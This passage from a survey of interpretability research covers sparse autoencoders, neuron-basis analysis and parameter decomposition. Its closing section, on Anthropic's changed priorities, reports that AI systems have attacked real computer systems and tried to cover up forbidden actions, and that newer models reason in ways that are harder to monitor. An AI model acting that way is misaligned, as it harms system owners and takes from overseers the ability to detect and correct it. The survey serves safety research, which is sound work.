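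Larger SAEs find things that smaller ones miss, but many of their latents look like compounds of the smaller SAEs' latents. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible parts, and they advised researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. The evidence for divisibility is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-latents explain only 55 percent of the variance in the latent directions, so something specific to Einstein may remain in the other 45 percent. Even when a direction can be approximated by combining others, the network may not build it from them. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical parts exist.

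### Different random seeds

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, making the matches as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

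The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many made sense. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no close match in the other SAE. Training for longer increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, which makes it less likely that larger SAEs approach a single ideal set. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed much more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ones had found that over 90 percent of latents recurred.

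A larger comparison makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the others. About 52 percent of latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. These unstable latents fired less often, typically on fragments of words or on punctuation. Switching them off harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable latents, even though four times as many were switched off to compensate for their rarity.

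The unstable directions also lay mostly within a lower-dimensional region that was similar from one SAE to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs find the same region but divide it up differently. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but a latent in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs disagreed even though this data had a definite list of features, so disagreement between seeds does not prove that a network lacks such a list. Activations and a sparsity rule may not be enough to identify it.

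### SAEs on random networks

Researchers often defend a set of latents on the grounds that people or language models can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this defense by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate it. Average scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially in the larger models. Some standard measures of reconstruction were similar too. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the trained model's usual representations of words with new random vectors.

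SAEs trained on random networks may score well because text already contains many sparse patterns. If a layer's input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few other directions, which an SAE can still pick out. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found parts that the network *learned*.

Latents from trained networks may still be meaningful, as Heap and colleagues point out. In random networks, latents at every depth mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens, whereas in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Tests that alter a latent and measure the effect on the model's predictions also avoid the problem, because a random network has no useful predictions to damage. Recurrence across seeds also seems to be a better check. When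 Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that scored highly.

### The atomic theory

Splitting and disagreement between SAEs look like evidence against a unique set of parts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that a unique set could exist and still produce both. Their theory starts from one postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input x, the model's representation f(x) is

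f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M "atomic" features, and z(x) lists how strongly each is present. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some positive constant γ,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two lists of K active features differ in at most 2K places, so this condition guarantees that different lists never produce the same vector.

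Peng and colleagues use this to prove a uniqueness theorem. The theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under that assumption, no other list of directions can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A shorter list that reproduces them exactly must use at least 2K directions on some inputs. Any list of the same length that reproduces them exactly with at most K directions per input is the same list in a different order.

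They compare the atoms to words. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by inventing one word for the pair, but would then need another word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. The theorem applies only if strengths vary freely. If "blue" and "square" were always either absent or present at full strength, a single "blue square" direction could replace the two exactly.

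Real SAEs have fewer latents than the supposed number of atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle, the second main theorem, covers this case. It concerns an SAE with m latents that allows the right number of active latents, K, and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. Such an SAE approximately recovers every atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

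where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the m most common. A larger SAE has a smaller T(m), so it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Latents that do not match atoms are what Peng and colleagues call molecules, mixtures of atoms that save space in an SAE that is too small.

The idea of molecules explains how splitting could be temporary. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and most texts about pets concern dogs or cats. An SAE with one latent available for these features learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all the atoms, so the general "pet" latent returns. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for such families of features. It predicts that a large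 enough SAE will have latents for both parent and child features.

### Tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the directions for Google's Gemini model and 69.4 percent of those for Nvidia's Nemotron model had a match in every larger SAE. More common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

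They looked for returning parents using labeled examples of word prefixes, places and species. On average, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents did best at every level of these hierarchies. The clearest case of a return is the latent for words that start with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words with each longer prefix on which this latent fires.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
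|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed some of the "a" direction. But these SAEs differed in sparsity as well as size. The smallest allowed 32 active latents per input and the largest 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The parent seems to have vanished because the sparsity limit was too tight, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs have more absorption. The parent's return is therefore weak evidence for the effect of size.

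The theory depends on choosing a suitable sparsity, and nobody knows K for a real model, though simulations suggest that the choice need not be exact. This prediction is hard to refute because a defender of the theory could blame any missing parent on an SAE that was too small or too sparse.

The persistence results are stronger evidence, since they held when every SAE allowed 128 active latents. They show that larger SAEs do not break up everything that smaller ones found. They are weaker evidence that the persistent directions are indivisible. Peng and colleagues counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match, and an equal blend of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each. A molecule in a small SAE could therefore count as a match for one of its atoms in a larger SAE. The theorem also guarantees much less than 70 percent. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square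 of their rank, for example, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the SAE's size.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it cannot show that they do. Its postulate allows no remainder, whereas the SAEs in the previous section left errors that more latents did not remove. The theorem also fails if many features share a plane, as in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that when one feature implies another, the atoms' directions are no longer strictly unique, although the inputs on which each atom is active can still be unique. Splitting and absorption arise in hierarchies of this kind.

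Most of the evidence of absorption comes from the residual streams of models that write text, and an embedding model's single summary of a text may be organized differently. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

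## The return to neurons, 2025 to 2026

Researchers had turned away from neurons because too many of them were hard to describe. From late 2025, several groups went back to check whether the neurons that a model uses on a given input are few enough and clear enough to serve as its parts. The architecture fixes the list of neurons, whereas SAEs trained on the same network can return different latents depending on the size, seed and sparsity penalty chosen. The neurons' activations also determine the MLP layer's output exactly, without the reconstruction error of an SAE.

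### Tracing circuits through neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together produce one behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, it should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the parts by their effect on the verb, then tested the top-ranked parts on 40 other pairs.

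Their measure, m, is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m comes from the intact model, m_C from the model with only the circuit working, and m_∅ from the model with every part held at its average. A circuit that does the whole job alone scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest of the model working. The score should then be 0. Otherwise, something outside the circuit can do the job too.

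Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output to represent neurons, and the single coordinates of that output have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better way of ranking the parts closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The older method estimates a part's effect by moving its activation in steps from one value to another, which gives noisy results in deep models. The newer method, RelP, replaces the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations that hold for the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests, which made neurons as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

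Arora and colleagues also gave the model a two-step task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

This is good evidence that the network uses its neurons, because every test altered the model itself. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron that tracks plural subjects in these sentences could do something unrelated in a recipe or a computer program, and tests on four grammar templates would not reveal that.

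### Rereading InceptionV1

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and was now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks and that researchers can study them without untangling anything first.

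One of those examples is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If he is right, the neuron detects a single feature that people had failed to recognize, and V shapes on quite different objects should also excite it. His interpretation still has to account for the details, such as whiskers, that had led Olah and colleagues to rule out a shared shape.

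Another example is the circuit in which a car detector feeds into neurons that mostly detect dogs. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the circuit is not a case of storage in superposition, since storage is useful only if something retrieves what was stored. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one. The toy models and the SAE results do not depend on this example, which comes from one image model.

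The last layer of InceptionV1 was a larger problem, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that kept the later layers from learning well, and says weak tools for inspecting neurons made the problem worse. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

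The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. The disagreement may come partly from the data, since real images contain many related features. The toy model also merged related features when it had too little room for them, much as Cammarata's small networks do.

The change from one car neuron to several also resembles feature splitting in SAEs. But the car neurons are in different networks, whereas two SAEs of different sizes divide the same network differently. The neurons could therefore be the right parts of each network even if networks of different sizes have no common list of parts.

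### Recursive generalization and the 90 percent estimate

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron extends its response from one thing to something related, and from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least readable neurons through training, and reports that they too extended their responses to related things.

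Almost any two things can seem related given enough intermediate steps, so the explanation is convincing only where someone has observed those steps during training. It also doesn't make the finished neuron simpler to use, because a person monitoring a model for "do it yourself" would still get alarms for "iy".

A neuron in most recent language models multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them, the gate, through a smooth relative of ReLU. The other sum can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "neuron pole", so a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean units. Cammarata roughly estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,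 about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. People will disagree about whether such things belong to one job, or whether the same idiom in two languages does. Some apparent extra jobs were errors by the auditing tool. For example, the tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Counting only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

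Bricken and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about neurons in 2023, but they included weak activations and studied a far smaller model, so the two results do not show how much of the improvement is real. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the same news summary, said that Cammarata's post was little more than a hunch. The objection was fair in October, before Goodfire had released its technical results on language models.

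### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The weak activations may still matter more than they appear to, because a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training compute, as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs.

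The team then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

The team tested its descriptions of neurons by giving them to another language model, which could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, because even a vague description like "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. In a harder test, the second model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the team substituted these predictions for the real activations. In the neuron's high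 range, this achieved 73 percent of the maximum possible repair of the damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

All these figures depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters asked for tests on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about behavior that nobody anticipated, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail for such behavior.

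### Judging a neuron by its output

The older verdict on neurons came mainly from the inputs that make them fire. But a neuron with activation a changes the residual stream in only one way, by adding

a·w

where w is a vector that training has fixed. Different inputs change a, which sets the size and sign of the addition, while w stays the same. Two inputs that seem unrelated may simply call for the same addition.

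Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by its inputs, but in both cases it has the same effect on the output, making the model more likely to produce the name "John". An automated description of its inputs does not mention that name.

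Some neurons still represent more than one concept when judged by their outputs. The lone neuron described by Bricken and colleagues, which fired on either of two features that needed different next words, would raise the probability of both words. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

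Their result depends on the J-lens, a readout tool that estimates the concepts present at a layer by averaging, over many positions in a text, how small changes at that layer affect later computation. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average, and such errors could hide a second concept or create a false one. The criterion is also narrow, because a neuron that adds the same vector in two situations would pass even though different later neurons might use that vector for different purposes. The modes that Tigges and colleagues defined are a better check for this because they take later neurons into account.

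Shone and Dunlap addressed two other reasons for giving up on neurons. One was that the meaning of a direction seemed to change between layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other was that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

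Neurons did better in practical tests than might be expected, given that nobody trained them for these tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Trained classifiers had also beaten SAE latents at detecting harmful requests, so neither neurons nor SAE latents have a clear advantage in detection.

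### The number of neurons per token

A list of clear parts may still be too long to use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their MLP neurons on every token.

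| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Larger models are therefore sparser in Goodfire's sense, but a full account of what they do on one token is longer.

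inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own figure looks less sparse under a wider count. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 selected expert neurons in each layer, about 7.8 percent, but left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. Including the shared expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group had not run that check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is.

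This is compatible with the estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main job, which concerns the clarity of single neurons and which the group planned to test separately. But it shows that a model can have clear neurons and still be far from understood. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a similar complaint about Cammarata's essay. According to the October news summary, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His percentage is hard to check, but 286,000 neurons on a single token are a lot to explain, even with a good description of each. Cammarata also acknowledged that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

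### Superposition in the residual stream

A model can have both clear neurons and superposition if they occur in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that a well-trained model near its full capacity will compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs more compression because all the layers write to it, whereas each MLP layer has its own neurons.

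Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. A rough calculation shows how interference builds up. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 for a stream with 4,096 dimensions. One connection that weak does little harm, but if 4,096 signals of equal strength arrive together with random signs, their sum is typically about √4,096 × 1/64 = 1, as large as the signal from a perfectly aligned direction. Superposition can therefore work only if few features are active at once or if training arranges the directions better than chance.

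Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition among neurons is possible by producing it in a toy network. But that network had only one hidden layer, so errors could not accumulate across further layers. Whether neurons in large models are also in superposition is an empirical question, and researchers at Anthropic were still treating neurons as polysemantic in August 2026.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a difficulty that would remain even if every part were clear. Suppose an early neuron adds the vector w to the residual stream and a later one reads the stream along v. Their direct connection has strength v·w. The stream has too few dimensions for every unrelated pair of vectors to be perpendicular, so the weights make some parts appear connected although they never act together on real text. Turner and colleagues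 call such connections interference weights and study how to recognize them by their effect on the model's output.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition takes the parts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple components,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Component i measures how much of the direction vᵢ the input contains and adds the same amount of uᵢ to the output. The components are trained to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any one input, so switching off the others should leave the model's output almost unchanged. A neuron is a special case of a component. In the matrix that carries an MLP layer's output to the residual stream, each neuron corresponds to a component that reads only that neuron. Parameter decomposition also allows components that read several neurons together or cover only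 part of what one neuron does.

The sum alone does not determine which components are right. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split into one component for each coordinate or equally well into components along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If every input lies on one of the diagonals, the diagonal split needs one component per input and the coordinate split needs two. The choice therefore depends on sparsity, as in an SAE, and on the inputs used in training. The advantage over an SAE is that the components must reproduce the network's own calculation, so they give some information about how the network works as well as what its activations look like.

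Linsefors cites a result from one such method, Goodfire's VPD, which found fewer live components in MLP layers than there are neurons. If MLP layers had a lot of superposition, one would expect more components than neurons. But the count is evidence against heavy superposition only if VPD finds nearly all of the components, and trained decompositions can easily miss rare ones, as SAEs have.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

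During this argument, the teams that had done most to develop SAEs were focusing less on full decomposition. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. According to the October news summary, Nanda later called Cammarata's work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability.

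Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

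Lindsey first gives reasons based on the needs of current safety work. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, long before anyone has a complete list of its parts.
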